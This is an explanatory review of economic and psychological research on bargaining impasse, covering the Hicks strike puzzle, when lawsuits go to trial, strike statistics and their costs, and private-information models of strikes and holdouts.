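# Why people fail to reach agreement: evidence from strikes, lawsuits and negotiations

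## Why a failure to agree needs explaining

Bargaining takes place when people could gain from a deal but disagree about its terms. A union and an employer bargain over wages, the two sides of a lawsuit over a settlement, and neighbouring states over a border. When talks fail, both sides are usually worse off. In a strike, workers lose wages and the firm loses output. In a lawsuit, the two sides spend money on lawyers that they could have split between them. Economists have tried to explain such failures since at least the 1930s, and legal scholars and psychologists later took up the question. Babcock and Loewenstein (2000), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, still called the cause of impasse a major unsolved riddle of the social sciences.

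An *impasse* is a negotiation that ends or drags on without agreement even though some deal would have left both sides better off. Each party has a *reservation value*, the worst deal it would accept rather than have no deal. The *bargaining range*, which older papers call the contract zone, is the set of deals that both parties prefer to no deal. If the owner of a used car would take anything above $8,000 and a buyer would pay up to $10,000, the range runs from $8,000 to $10,000. If they fail to agree, they lose $2,000 of possible gain between them. Neither knows the other's reservation value, and each has a reason to misstate their own.

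### The Hicks puzzle

Economists often credit the puzzle of why strikes happen to the British economist John Hicks, but Kennan (1987) later put it most sharply in a handbook chapter, *The economics of strikes*. "There is no commonly accepted economic theory of strikes," Kennan wrote (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?*, 2007), and he traced the problem to the theories themselves. A theory that could predict a strike would also give both sides a reason to avoid it. Suppose an economist can predict that a strike will last six weeks and end at $31 an hour. The union and the employer can make the same prediction, so they could sign at $31 on the first day and keep six weeks of wages and profits.

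In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), Hicks based the argument on two curves. One shows the highest wage an employer would pay to avoid a strike of a given expected length. It rises because a longer strike costs him more. The other shows how long workers would strike rather than accept a given wage. It falls because they will hold out longer against a very low wage than a moderate one. The wage at which the curves cross is the most that a skilful union negotiator can get. If the union asks for more, the employer expects the strike to collapse before it costs him as much as the raise would. If both sides know both curves, they can settle without a strike.

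Hicks therefore attributed most strikes to "faulty negotiation". Union leaders expect the employer to give way, while the employer believes the men cannot hold out long enough to make giving way worthwhile. Hicks thought that adequate knowledge would always make a settlement possible, and he recommended regular joint meetings where each side could learn the other's circumstances. He also argued that a strike tends to worsen the terms a union can get, because the union's staying power declines as the strike goes on and the employer will pay only to avoid what remains of the stoppage.

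If strikes are mistakes, as Hicks argued, they should occur more or less at random. Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969) tested this in *Bargaining Theory, Trade Unions, and Industrial Strike Activity* by looking for conditions that make disputes more likely. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) reports that strikes in their data were rarer when unemployment was high and when real wages had been growing, a pattern that random mistakes would not normally produce. Other economists defended the mistake theory by arguing that people take more care when a mistake would do more harm. In this account, unions and firms write rules in advance for the disputes that would hurt them most, and strikes break out over the rest.

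### The condition for trial

The arithmetic is easier to follow in lawsuits, because both parties know that a court will decide if talks fail. John Gould, Richard Posner and William Landes worked out the economics in the early 1970s, Landes in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (1971, reprinted as Landes 1974). Danzon and Lillard's *Settlement Out of Court* applies the idea to medical malpractice claims, and puts it in terms of the least the plaintiff will ask and the most the defendant will offer.

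Let J be the sum at stake. Let P be the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, and D the defendant's estimate of that same chance. Each side pays its own costs of trial. By going to court the plaintiff expects P × J minus the plaintiff's costs, and will accept no less in a settlement. The defendant expects to lose D × J plus the defendant's costs, and will pay no more. No settlement can satisfy both when the first figure exceeds the second. Moving the costs to one side gives the condition for trial, where C stands for the two sides' costs added together:

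(P − D) × J > C

The case must go to court if the gap between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the stake, is larger than their joint costs. For a $100,000 claim with costs of $15,000 a side, the gap would have to be more than 30 percentage points.

| Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Plaintiff's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Room to settle |
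|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | $45,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| 70% | 50% | $55,000 | $65,000 | $10,000 |
| 80% | 40% | $65,000 | $55,000 | none |
| 30% | 10% | $15,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |

When the parties agree about the odds, the room to settle equals the whole $30,000 that a trial would cost them. Each percentage point of disagreement removes $1,000, so at a gap of thirty points nothing is left. The strength of the case makes no difference, since a weak claim with estimates of 30% and 10% leaves as much room as a strong one with estimates of 70% and 50%. In a larger claim, however, each point of disagreement removes more money. If the stake is $500,000 and the costs are unchanged, estimates of 70% and 50% differ by $100,000, and the parties go to court over a disagreement that would not have stopped them from settling the smaller case.

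C should include only costs that a settlement would save. Klerman and Lee (2025) point out in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that a plaintiff whose lawyer takes a third of the proceeds either way saves no fees by settling. If the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 70% and the defendant puts it at 50%, such a plaintiff would hold out for $70,000 instead of $55,000, which is more than the $65,000 the defendant would pay. The formula also treats a certain $50,000 and an even chance of $100,000 as equally good. Robert Rhee objects to this in an article on how to price a legal dispute, arguing that a party should also weigh how widely verdicts vary and how much confidence an estimate deserves. He argues that the common conclusion that most trials are "errors" depends on leaving these out.

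A more serious doubt is whether the two sides will settle whenever some sum suits both. They will certainly end up in court if no such sum exists, but Klerman and Lee observe that it is much less obvious that they will settle if one does. Suppose the plaintiff would accept as little as $55,000 and the defendant would pay as much as $65,000. Each gives a secret figure to a third party, who splits the difference if the plaintiff's figure is no higher than the defendant's and otherwise sends them to trial. Hoping for a better price, the plaintiff writes $62,000 and the defendant writes $58,000, so they go to trial even though any sum between $55,000 and $65,000 would have suited both. Klerman and Lee trace the general problem to Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed in 1983 that when each party alone knows its own limit, and a worthwhile deal may or may not exist, no voluntary procedure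 can secure every worthwhile deal without money from outside.

Friedman and Wittman (2003) accept the further criticism that the early trial models left out how each side would respond to the other having a different but equally valid estimate. A plaintiff who estimates an 80% chance of winning has some reason to lower that estimate on discovering that an equally well-informed defendant puts it at 40%. The condition for trial specifies how far apart the two forecasts must be, but it does not explain why they would stay apart after months of talks.

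### Five explanations

Most economists explain failures to agree by private information, meaning that one party knows something the other does not. A firm that could afford a large raise has an incentive to say it can't, so the union has reason to doubt it. Sitting through a strike is more persuasive, because a shutdown costs a profitable firm more than a struggling one. On this view, profitable firms settle quickly at high wages, and less profitable firms go through a strike to get lower ones. That pattern alone does not confirm the explanation, because Hicks also expected wage settlements to fall as a strike went on, for a different reason. The explanation also predicts that impasse should disappear when both sides know the same facts, which is a better test of it.

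Excessive optimism can prevent agreement even when neither side has private information. Two lawyers can read the same file and each overestimate their own client's chance of winning. In the example where the plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance at 80% and the defendant puts it at 40%, the defendant expects to win with a 60% chance, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 140%. If optimism is to blame, people who put their chances at 80% should win much less often than that. In the usual models of private information, by contrast, each side's forecasts are right on average, given what that side knows.

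Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge facts or fairness in one's own favour without meaning to deceive. It is present when a person's role changes their judgment, so that they would find the other side's figure fair if they were in the other role. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, ran simulated strikes and found that the size of the negotiators' bias strongly predicted how long the strikes lasted. Hicks described something similar in 1932, when he wrote that a man whose employer cuts a long-standing wage feels cheated as well as poorer.

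People may also misread the other side. They may rate a proposal lower because an opponent made it (reactive devaluation), or assume that any gain for the opponent is a loss for them (the fixed-pie perception). If so, the same terms should be better received when a neutral person proposes them. Hicks thought that a party might find it easier to yield to an impartial arbitrator than to its opponent.

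The last explanation is that people refuse a deal out of anger, loyalty to a group, or sacred values, which they will not trade for money. They may understand the figures perfectly well, and a larger payment will not bring agreement closer. In a mild version from Chun and colleagues, workers value solidarity for its own sake, so a strike can be worthwhile even if it wins a wage no better than the one already offered.

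A single dispute can fit several of these accounts. When about 73,000 workers struck at General Motors in 2007, the blog Marginal Revolution presented three explanations, and the basic facts of the strike don't rule out any of them. One newspaper reported that the union felt it had to draw a line. The economist David Card suggested that strikers might be forcing employers to reveal how profitable they are. The blog's author guessed that the workers had committed themselves in advance to resisting.

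### When failure is not a mistake

Some negotiations should fail. If the visitor in the earlier example thinks the car is worth only $7,000, no bargaining range exists, and the owner is right to keep it. This failure is efficient because no deal would have left both parties better off, and it does not count as an impasse under the definition above. The lawsuit with the 80% and 40% estimates looks similar because the parties again see no deal acceptable to both. But suppose the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 60%. On average, a trial will leave the plaintiff with $45,000 and cost the defendant $75,000, so a $60,000 settlement would have left each of them $15,000 better off. They did not settle because at least one of them was wrong about the odds.

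A union may also strike to protect its reputation. Hicks allowed an exception for unions whose weapons would "grow rusty if unused." He thought able leaders would strike now and then so that employers kept taking the threat seriously. Such a strike can make sense for the union without being efficient for the two sides together, because the employer loses much of what the union gains in later rounds.

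Chun and colleagues show that both sides can end up in a strike even with no secrets and no errors. In their model the union and the firm spend money every year preparing for a possible fight, and a union that loses a strike dissolves, which puts an end to that spending. Let E be the yearly preparation costs of both sides together, K the joint cost of one strike, w the union's chance of winning and δ the weight that each side gives to next year's money relative to this year's. A strike follows when

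K < δ × (1 − w) × E / (1 − δ)

Suppose E is $10 million, K is $40 million and the union's chance is one half. If δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is $45 million and the two sides fight. If δ is 0.8, it is $20 million and they settle. Caring more about the future makes a strike likelier, contrary to the usual lesson about repeated dealings. Money is still wasted. Both sides would do better if they could promise to stop preparing, but neither can check that the other has kept such a promise. Chun and colleagues cite the 1981 American air traffic controllers' walkout, when President Reagan fired the strikers, as an example of a strike with lasting effects on bargaining power.

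In court, the equivalent motive is precedent. Suppose both sides put the plaintiff's chance at 60%, but the plaintiff, who has similar suits waiting, values a public win at $200,000, while the defendant would lose only $100,000. The plaintiff will accept no less than $105,000, and the defendant will pay no more than $75,000. Although they agree about the odds, a trial is better for them jointly because a settlement would produce no ruling. Unequal stakes can also encourage settlement, as when a doctor who fears for her reputation pays extra to avoid a finding of malpractice. People outside the case also have an interest in trials, because judges make case law from disputes that someone refused to settle, and the prospect of trial gives others a reason to be careful.

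### What field records and experiments can each show

Court files and strike records cover experienced negotiators with real stakes, but they almost never show reservation values. Without these, a researcher cannot tell an efficient failure to agree from an inefficient one. The cases that reach trial are also not a random sample of disputes. Babcock and Loewenstein add that good measures of uncertainty are rare, so field tests of private information have mostly examined side predictions, such as the link between wages and the length of strikes.

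In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the reservation values and so knows that a bargaining range exists even when the subjects fail to agree. In *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, Sopher (1990) had people divide a sum of money that shrank with each period of disagreement, in games with complete information. They disagreed often, and kept doing so with practice. This is evidence against explaining disagreement by private information alone, but it is not conclusive. Babcock and Loewenstein note that experimenters struggle to control what subjects believe, and a player who knows how much money there is to divide may still be unsure how stubborn the other player is.

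An experiment of this kind can show that a cause can produce impasse when other things are held constant. Estimating how many actual strikes or trials it accounts for requires field records, because laboratory subjects usually play for small sums and have no members to answer to or reputation to protect. For that reason, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in an earlier article also called *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, present their experiments on self-serving bias alongside a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

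## How often strikes happen, how long they last and what they cost

Strikes are the best-documented kind of impasse. American government publications on strikes go back to 1880, and the British series on working days lost begins in 1891. This lets researchers estimate how common strikes are and what they cost, which they can rarely do for business deals that collapse in private.

### What the counts measure

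Incidence is the share of contract negotiations that lead to a strike, and duration is the time from the walkout to the return to work. Days lost, which American statisticians call days of idleness, is the number of strikers multiplied by the working days each one missed. These measures can move in different directions, and the same number of days lost can come from quite different failures to agree. A strike by a thousand workers at one plant that lasts fifty working days and a one-day protest by fifty thousand workers both add up to 50,000 days lost.

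Incidence is the most useful measure for explaining impasse and the hardest to obtain. It requires a list of all negotiations, including the many that ended without a stoppage, but statistical agencies list only stoppages and omit many of those. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) covers only stoppages of at least 1,000 workers that last a full weekday shift. It counts strikes together with lockouts, in which the employer shuts the workers out, and excludes workers elsewhere who run out of materials because of the dispute. According to Fortune's *How many strikes took place in 2021* (2022), the Bureau reported every stoppage of six or more workers until 1982, but dropped the smaller ones after budget cuts under President Reagan.

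The Bureau counted 30 stoppages in 2025, while the Labor Action Tracker, an independent database started at Cornell University, counted 298 strikes and 5 lockouts. The Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* (2026) compares the two counts and gives the example of a four-day strike by 580 minor-league hockey players that was too small for the official one. It also reports that 58% of private-sector employees work for firms with fewer than 1,000 staff.

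Lyddon argues in *The Sea Change in UK Strike Statistics* that the Office for National Statistics broke a series that had been consistent for over a century when it twice revised its definition of a "stoppage". The Office had already suspended data collection in April 2020 because of the pandemic. Such revisions should affect the number of days lost less than the number of strikes, because regrouping the same walkouts into more or fewer strikes doesn't change the total days missed.

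### From the 1970s to 2026

In the United States, 424 large stoppages began in 1974, involving about 1.8 million workers. The yearly averages below come from the annual figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Trends in Work Stoppages* and *Annual work stoppages involving 1,000 or more workers*, with the 2025 release added. The figures for every year use the same threshold of 1,000 workers, so the 1982 change in reporting cannot explain the fall.

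| Period | Stoppages per year | Workers per year | Days lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 289 | 1,488,000 | 26.0 million |
| 1980s | 83 | 507,000 | 11.8 million |
| 1990s | 35 | 271,000 | 4.6 million |
| 2000s | 20 | 128,000 | 3.7 million |
| 2010s | 15 | 148,000 | 1.2 million |
| 2020–2025 | 24 | 211,000 | 4.4 million |

Some of the later averages mostly reflect a single year. In 2023, when 160,000 screen actors struck, large stoppages led to 16.7 million lost workdays, more than in the other five years of the last period combined. But those lost days were only about 0.04% of American working time, compared with 0.16% in 1974 and 0.43% in 1959.

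Shrinking unions explain part of the decline in strikes. The share of American employees in unions fell from roughly a quarter in the 1970s to about a tenth in recent years, but the number of large strikes fell by about 95% between the 1970s and the 2010s. Unions also struck much less often when their contracts came up for renewal.

In 2025 the 30 large stoppages involved 306,800 workers, 13% more than the year before, but the number of workdays lost fell from 3.4 million to about 1.5 million. Most of the strikers were state and local government employees, who stayed out for about three days each, while private-sector strikers averaged more than ten. Compared with the 1970s, there were a tenth as many stoppages, each about twice as large, and the average striker missed five days of work instead of seventeen. Only monthly figures exist so far for 2026. The Bureau's *Work Stoppages Home Page*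 lists two stoppages beginning in April, with 5,400 workers, and the annual total is due in February 2027.

The independent count points to a different trend. Johnnie Kallas, who launched the Labor Action Tracker, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up* that strikes declined broadly in 2025, although healthcare strikes rose by 58.3%. The Tracker recorded 1.2 million strike days in healthcare and nearly 700,000 in manufacturing. Together, these exceed the Bureau's total for the whole economy, so strikes below the official threshold probably account for a good deal of lost work, though the two sources may count days differently. Long strikes are also fairly common, with close to 18% of strikers out for more than a month in 2024, according to Pittsburgh Union Progress' *Labor action tracker report shares some striking facts about 2024* (2025).

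The measures diverged even more in Canada, where the numbers of strikes and strikers both fell in 2025 but days lost rose from 2.4 million to 4.3 million, the most since 1990 (The Maple, 2026). Canada's total was almost three times the American one, though Canada has about an eighth of the population. Part of the gap arises because the Canadian count includes much smaller disputes.

### How often a negotiation ends in a strike

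To measure incidence properly, researchers have had to compile their own lists of negotiations. In *Strike incidence and duration in British manufacturing industry in the 1980s*, Ingram and Metcalf (1991) used about 70,000 pay settlements recorded by the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' organisation. About 1 in 40 involved a strike, and the average strike lasted 12 days, which comes to less than a third of a day per settlement. Strikes were more frequent and longer where a workplace had several unions, and less frequent and shorter after British labour law changed during the decade.

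Strikes were more common among large American manufacturers a generation earlier. In *Longitudinal Analysis of Strike Activity*, Card (1987) followed 253 pairs of unions and employers through 2,543 negotiations between 1955 and 1979. After correcting for strikes missing from the records, he estimated a 14.1% chance of a strike in each negotiation. In an average week, about 14% of ongoing strikes were settled. At that rate, half of strikes end within five weeks and one in twenty lasts more than twenty weeks. The average strike lasts about seven weeks, which amounts to roughly one week of strike per negotiation when those without strikes are included. Big plants bargaining every two or three years differ in many ways from the smaller British groups, so the comparison is weak evidence about national temperament. In both samples, agreement without a strike was by far the most common result.

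Card observed the same pairs repeatedly, so he could estimate how one strike affects the chance of another. Earlier researchers had found that a strike made the next one less likely. Once Card allowed for some pairs being more prone to strikes than others, he at first found no effect. Then he separated the strikes by length. After a strike of two weeks or less, the chance of a strike at the next negotiation was 10 percentage points higher than after a peaceful settlement. After a longer strike, it was 5 to 7 points lower. If the chance after a peaceful settlement is 15%, for example, it is 25% after a short strike and 8–10% after a longer one. These opposite effects had cancelled out when he counted all strikes together.

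Card suggested that the willingness to strike might depend on something that only a long strike uses up, such as the members' savings or their discontent, so a short strike would suggest that plenty remains. He also noted that unions tend to win short strikes more often than long ones, and a union that has just won may be more willing to strike again. He could not separate these explanations with his data. The data do count against the simple explanation that the parties learn from any strike how to avoid the next, because strikes would then become rarer after short disputes too.

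The likelihood of a strike also depended on when the previous contract expired and how long it had lasted. For the same union and employer, a strike was 12 to 15 percentage points likelier when the contract expired between June and November than between December and May. Negotiators choose expiry dates in advance, so if strikes are costly accidents, they should avoid the months when strikes are likelier, yet many contracts expired in those months. Card treated this as evidence against the accident theory, provided that a strike costs as much in winter as in summer, which he could not check directly. The evidence on contract length fits the theory better. A strike was about six percentage points likelier after a three-year contract than after a two-year one, but longer contracts also mean fewer negotiations. The number of strikes per year was about the same, so the parties could not have reduced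 it by changing the contract length.

Strikes were also 9 to 11 percentage points less likely when a clause limited the talks to a few issues, usually wages. Card suggested that both this and the effect of contract length might arise because strikes are more likely when the parties know less about each other. A union and employer have more to find out if they last bargained three years ago than if they bargained last year, and they need to know less about which trade-offs the other side would accept when they negotiate only over wages.

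### Strikes and the business cycle

Evidence from the United States and Canada broadly suggests that strikes last longer in slumps. The evidence that they are more common in good times is weaker. Unions might be expected to strike in good times because the employer has orders to fill and strikers can find temporary work elsewhere. In a slump the employer has full warehouses and can sit out a dispute, so the strikes that do occur should last longer. But one study of 6,000 British manufacturing negotiations in the 1980s found more strikes in bad times, and another of over 6,000 American contracts between 1970 and 1981 found no link between the business cycle and how long strikes lasted.

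Devereux and Hart (2008), in *A Good Time to Stay Out?*, reviewed these results and tested them on 10,870 strikes at British engineering companies between 1920 and 1970. Their records covered slumps as severe as that of the early 1930s, when about a quarter of workers in engineering districts were unemployed. The share of companies with a strike tended to fall when unemployment rose, but the estimates were imprecise, and the link was statistically significant only for pay disputes over the whole fifty years.

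Strikes over pay lasted longer when unemployment was high. But for the years after the Second World War, Devereux and Hart found a much smaller effect when they compared strikes involving the same union and the same company. Much of the apparent effect of a slump therefore came from a change in who was striking. If the unions that still strike in bad times are the ones whose disputes always run long, the average strike will last longer even though no union holds out longer than before.

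They also found that unions got better results when national unemployment was lower. This doesn't resolve the Hicks puzzle, since both sides can see the unemployment rate and could settle accordingly.

### Losses to firms and their customers

*The Impact of Strikes on Shareholder Equity* (Becker and Olson, 1986) used share prices to estimate what strikes cost firms. It compared the share returns of American companies that had strikes of 1,000 or more workers between 1962 and 1982 with the returns predicted from the market's movements. The average strike cut shareholders' wealth by 4.1%. Investors partly foresaw the strikes but underestimated their cost. Strikes hurt both sides through lost output and lost customers, but share prices also fall when investors expect a firm to pay higher wages. That money goes to the workers, so the 4.1% overstates the combined loss to firms and workers.

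Some of the damage from a strike can appear years later in the product. In the mid-1990s the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone demanded concessions from workers at its plant in Decatur, Illinois, and hired replacements when they went on strike. Krueger and Mas (2004), in *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations*, compared the failure records of tyres made at Decatur and at the company's other plants before, during and after the dispute. Defects at Decatur rose during the dispute and were especially common around the time the company demanded the concessions, and again when replacement workers and returning strikers worked side by side. Krueger and Mas estimated that the extra defects caused more than 40 deaths.

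A case study of one plant cannot show that disputes usually lower quality, but Mas found something similar at Caterpillar, a construction-equipment maker that had a 531-day stoppage in 1994–95. In *Labour Unrest and the Quality of Production* (2008), he reported that machines built at its American plants during the unrest sold for about 5% less second-hand. At Decatur, defects were high even when no one was on the picket line, which suggests that ill will and disrupted teams did some harm that a count of days lost does not measure.

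### Harm to people outside the dispute

Strikes can harm people who have no say in the negotiations, such as hospital patients. Gruber and Kleiner (2012), in *Do Strikes Kill?*, studied nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004. They compared patients admitted during a strike with patients admitted to the same hospital at other times, and compared the difference with changes at hospitals that had no strike. Deaths in hospital were 18.3% higher among patients admitted during a strike, and readmissions within 30 days were 5.7% higher. These are relative increases, so if 2 in every 100 patients would normally die, the estimate implies about 2.4 during a strike. Patients admitted during strikes looked about as ill as usual, which makes it less likely that hospitals had sent healthier patients elsewhere, though records don't show every difference in how sick people are.

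In transport strikes, people who are not on strike can lose more working time than the strikers. London Underground drivers held two 24-hour walkouts in one week of April 2026 over a plan to reorganise their shifts. *London Tube Strikes In 2026 Could Cost The UK Economy* (CLH News, 2026) reported an estimate by the Centre for Economics and Business Research, a consultancy, that between 320,000 and 630,000 working days were lost that week, mostly by commuters who could not reach work. The consultancy put the cost at between £130 million and £250 million, or about £400 per lost day.

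That estimate rests on assumptions about how many people could not work, and its range is wide because those assumptions are uncertain. It leaves out congestion and lost restaurant trade, which would raise the cost. People who catch up on their work the following week would lower it. The official British count of days lost to strikes would include the drivers' days but not the commuters'.

Strikes can harm outsiders much more than the people who decide on them, which complicates the puzzle of why people fail to agree. In the earlier lawsuit example, the $30,000 that a trial would waste belongs to the two parties, so they have a reason to save it. A union and an employer have less reason to save a commuter's working day, though they may still care about it because the public can get angry with either of them.

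### What strikers lose and gain

Strikers usually lose their wages during a strike, though strike pay and other work may offset some of the loss. The number of years they need to recover the lost wages is the share of a year's pay they gave up divided by the extra raise the strike won. Workers who strike for six weeks lose about 11.5% of a year's pay. If the strike added three percentage points to the raise the employer would have given anyway, they need almost four years to make up the loss.

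It is hard to know what raise strikers would have had anyway. In 2025 about 3,200 Boeing machinists in Missouri and Illinois struck for five months and secured a 24% general wage increase over the life of their contract, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a stronger right to strike. If the whole raise took effect at once and they would have had none without striking, the machinists would recover their lost wages in under two years. If they could have had 20% anyway, recovering them would take more than ten years.

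Pay is often only one of the demands. Staffing was a main issue in 34 of the 54 American healthcare strikes of 2025, and pay in 32, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Its *22 healthcare strikes in 2026* (2026) reports that nurses at Henry Ford Genesys Hospital in Michigan ended a 411-day strike that year with a contract that included protections for staffing ratios, seniority rights for strikers and a 13% increase for below-market wages. A nurse with no other income during the strike would need nearly nine years to make up the lost pay from the 13% raise alone, which is longer than many people stay in one job. Whether the strike was worth it also depends on how much the nurses valued safer staffing.

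Lists of settlements can't show whether strikes raise pay, because they rarely include what a similar group obtained without striking. In *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions*, Massenkoff and Wilmers (2024) followed workers' pay before and after strikes and found no average gain since the 1980s, whereas strikes in earlier decades had generally raised wages. That average can include strikes that prevented a pay cut and strikes that won raises in tight labour markets, such as the one after the pandemic. The finding fits the long decline in strikes shown in the table, since unions have less reason to strike when striking no longer raises pay. It also makes the remaining strikes harder to explain, because if the average striker gives up wages and gets no raise for it, workers either wanted something other than money or expected to do better than they did.

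## The view that impasse comes from private information

A firm that cannot afford a raise and a firm that would rather not pay one will both tell a union that they cannot afford it. In 1990 New York City told its municipal unions that it was short of money. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *The Determinants of U.S. Labor Disputes*, quote one union leader's reply that the city had forecast a deficit every year under Mayor Koch and had run a surplus each time. The city may have been telling the truth in 1990, but it would have made the same claim if it had the money.

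A firm's willingness to endure a strike is better evidence of its finances than its claims are, because a strike costs a struggling firm less than a profitable one. Cramton and Tracy cite a documentary on the 1984 talks between General Motors Canada and its union. On the fifth day of the strike, a union leader said a month on strike might persuade him that the company had no more to offer, but five days could not.

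This offers an answer to the Hicks puzzle. The two sides can't sign on the first day at the terms that will end the strike, because the union does not yet know what the firm can afford and the firm cannot prove it. The strike wastes money, and afterwards both sides would rather have signed at the start, but neither made a mistake given what it knew.

### How a strike sorts rich firms from poor ones

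Suppose a firm's output over the life of a contract is worth either 20 or 10. The firm knows which, but the union knows only that there is a 60% chance it is 20. Workers earn nothing during a strike. The union could ask for 10, which the firm would pay in either case. Instead it asks for 15 at once, or 10 after a strike.

A poor firm can't pay 15, so it takes the strike. A rich firm keeps 5 if it pays 15. If it pretends to be poor, it pays only 10 but loses part of the contract to the strike, so it keeps 10 multiplied by the share of the contract that is left. If the strike destroys half the contract's value, the rich firm keeps 5 either way and gains nothing by pretending. With a strike that long, the union gets 15 from a rich firm and 5 from a poor one, an average of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11. That is more than the 10 it would get by asking for 10 at once, so the union risks a strike. Strikes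 then happen 40% of the time, and only at firms that really are poor.

The same arithmetic works for other opening demands.

| Opening demand | Share of the contract a strike must destroy | Union's average pay | Rich firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 20% | 10.4 | 8 |
| 15 | 50% | 11 | 5 |
| 20 | 100% | 12 | 0 |

The gamble is worth taking only if the union thinks a rich firm is more likely than a poor one. If the chance of a rich firm were 40%, asking for 15 would bring in 9 on average, so the union would take the safe 10.

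According to the last row of the table, a union that cares only about average pay should ask for 20 and never work for a poor firm, but real strikes rarely last a whole contract. Card (1988), in *Strikes and Wages*, used a fuller version of this model to infer that workers dislike risk a good deal, because they accept less from rich firms to get something from poor ones.

The example also assumes that the union can commit to a long strike. Once the firm has refused 15, the union knows that the firm is poor, and both would gain by signing at 10 the same afternoon. But if the strike lasted only 5% of the contract, a rich firm that refused 15 would keep 9.5 instead of 5. Rich firms would then refuse too, so the union would learn nothing from a refusal. Economists use the term Coase property for the result that the faster one offer can follow another, the shorter the strike and the more of the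 gains the firm keeps. As Chun and colleagues point out, anyone who explains strikes this way has to explain why the union doesn't make a new offer the next morning. One answer is that revising an offer takes time and trouble.

### Signalling and attrition

Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, sorted the theories into three families and compared their predictions with North American strike records. The example above belongs to the *screening* family, in which the side that lacks the information makes a high demand and lowers it over time. In *signalling* models, the informed side reveals what it knows by how long it chooses to wait before making its offer. In *attrition* models, neither side compromises. Each is unsure what the fight costs the other, and whoever holds out longer takes the whole prize.

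Cramton and Tracy (2003), in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, set out a signalling model in which the wait follows a simple rule. The union makes an opening demand that a firm would just accept if its workforce were worth m to it. A firm with a lower value, v, waits until this share of the contract period has passed:

(m − v) / (m + c)

Here c is what the firm pays during the dispute minus what the workers receive, scaled by the cost of the dispute. If c is zero and m is 100, a firm worth 95 waits for 5% of a three-year contract, or about eight weeks, and a firm worth 90 waits twice as long. Each then offers the wage the two sides would have agreed on if the union had known v from the start.

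This removes the Coase property, but Cramton and Tracy concede that their model stops the union from improving its own offer while it waits for the firm to reply. In a later article, Kennan and Wilson calculated that simple signalling models produce strikes of realistic length only if unions are implausibly impatient.

Attrition models, which began as an account of animals fighting over territory, describe strikes as contests of endurance. Many strikers see strikes that way too, but a wage is easy to split, and most modern strikes end in compromise. The models are better suited to disputes over things the parties can't divide, such as whether an employer will recognise a union.

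### Working on under an expired contract

Most delay in American wage bargaining takes the form of holdouts rather than strikes. In a holdout, union members keep working on the old terms after their contract expires while talks continue. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, counted holdouts and strikes in 5,002 negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Holdouts occurred in 47% of them and strikes in 10%. The median holdout lasted 32 days and the median strike 27.

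A holdout costs the firm money, though less than a strike. Workers may follow the rule book to the letter and do nothing beyond it. During one dispute, pilots at American Airlines lowered their landing gear early and flew at lower altitudes to waste fuel. In 1990, when the parcel company UPS's labor contract was about to expire, customers switched to other carriers because they feared a strike.

In this account, a union in a dispute can either strike or keep working under the old contract. Striking is more attractive when inflation has eroded the old wage or when temporary jobs are easy to find. In the records, the share of negotiations ending in some kind of dispute changed fairly little from year to year, while the share ending in a strike changed a lot, which suggests that unions were mostly switching between the two. Cramton and Tracy also found that strikes were more likely after real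 wages had fallen and when unemployment was low, though both links weakened after 1981. They suggest this was because unions had become more afraid that firms would replace strikers permanently.

The old wage has no real role in a model where the union can only strike or settle, so the wage result supports the version with holdouts. It is weaker evidence that private information causes strikes, because Ashenfelter and Johnson had predicted fewer strikes after real wage growth for a different reason.

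Cramton and Tracy's model matches the median holdout of 32 days if the union is unsure of the workforce's value by only 7% either way, so a small amount of private information can delay agreement for a month. With that uncertainty, the model predicts disputes in 52% of negotiations, compared with 57% in the records. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because the basic version predicts disputes in more than half of negotiations however small the uncertainty. In utilities, the actual share was 43%, below that minimum.

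### Uncertainty and strikes

If strikes reveal hidden profits, they should be more common where profits are harder to guess. Joseph Tracy tested this in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, using major American negotiations between 1973 and 1977. Nobody can observe a union's uncertainty directly, so he used the volatility of the firm's share price as a proxy, assuming that investors and union negotiators are about equally unsure of the firm's future.

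Firms with more volatile share prices had more strikes and longer ones. A rise of one standard deviation in volatility added 8 days to the average strike of 50 days. When negotiations without a strike were counted as zero days, the average was 7.5 days and the same rise added 2.5. The effect came from price movements specific to the firm, and swings in the whole stock market made no difference. The theory predicts this, because a union can follow the market as easily as the firm can.

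The result has not held everywhere. Cramton and Tracy found the same link in American negotiations from 1970 to 1981 but not in those from 1982 to 1989. In Japanese data for 1970 to 1990, disputes were rarer in industries with more industry-specific uncertainty. Share prices may also be volatile for reasons that cause strikes directly, such as a threatened plant closure. The volatility would then reflect trouble at the firm rather than the union's ignorance of it.

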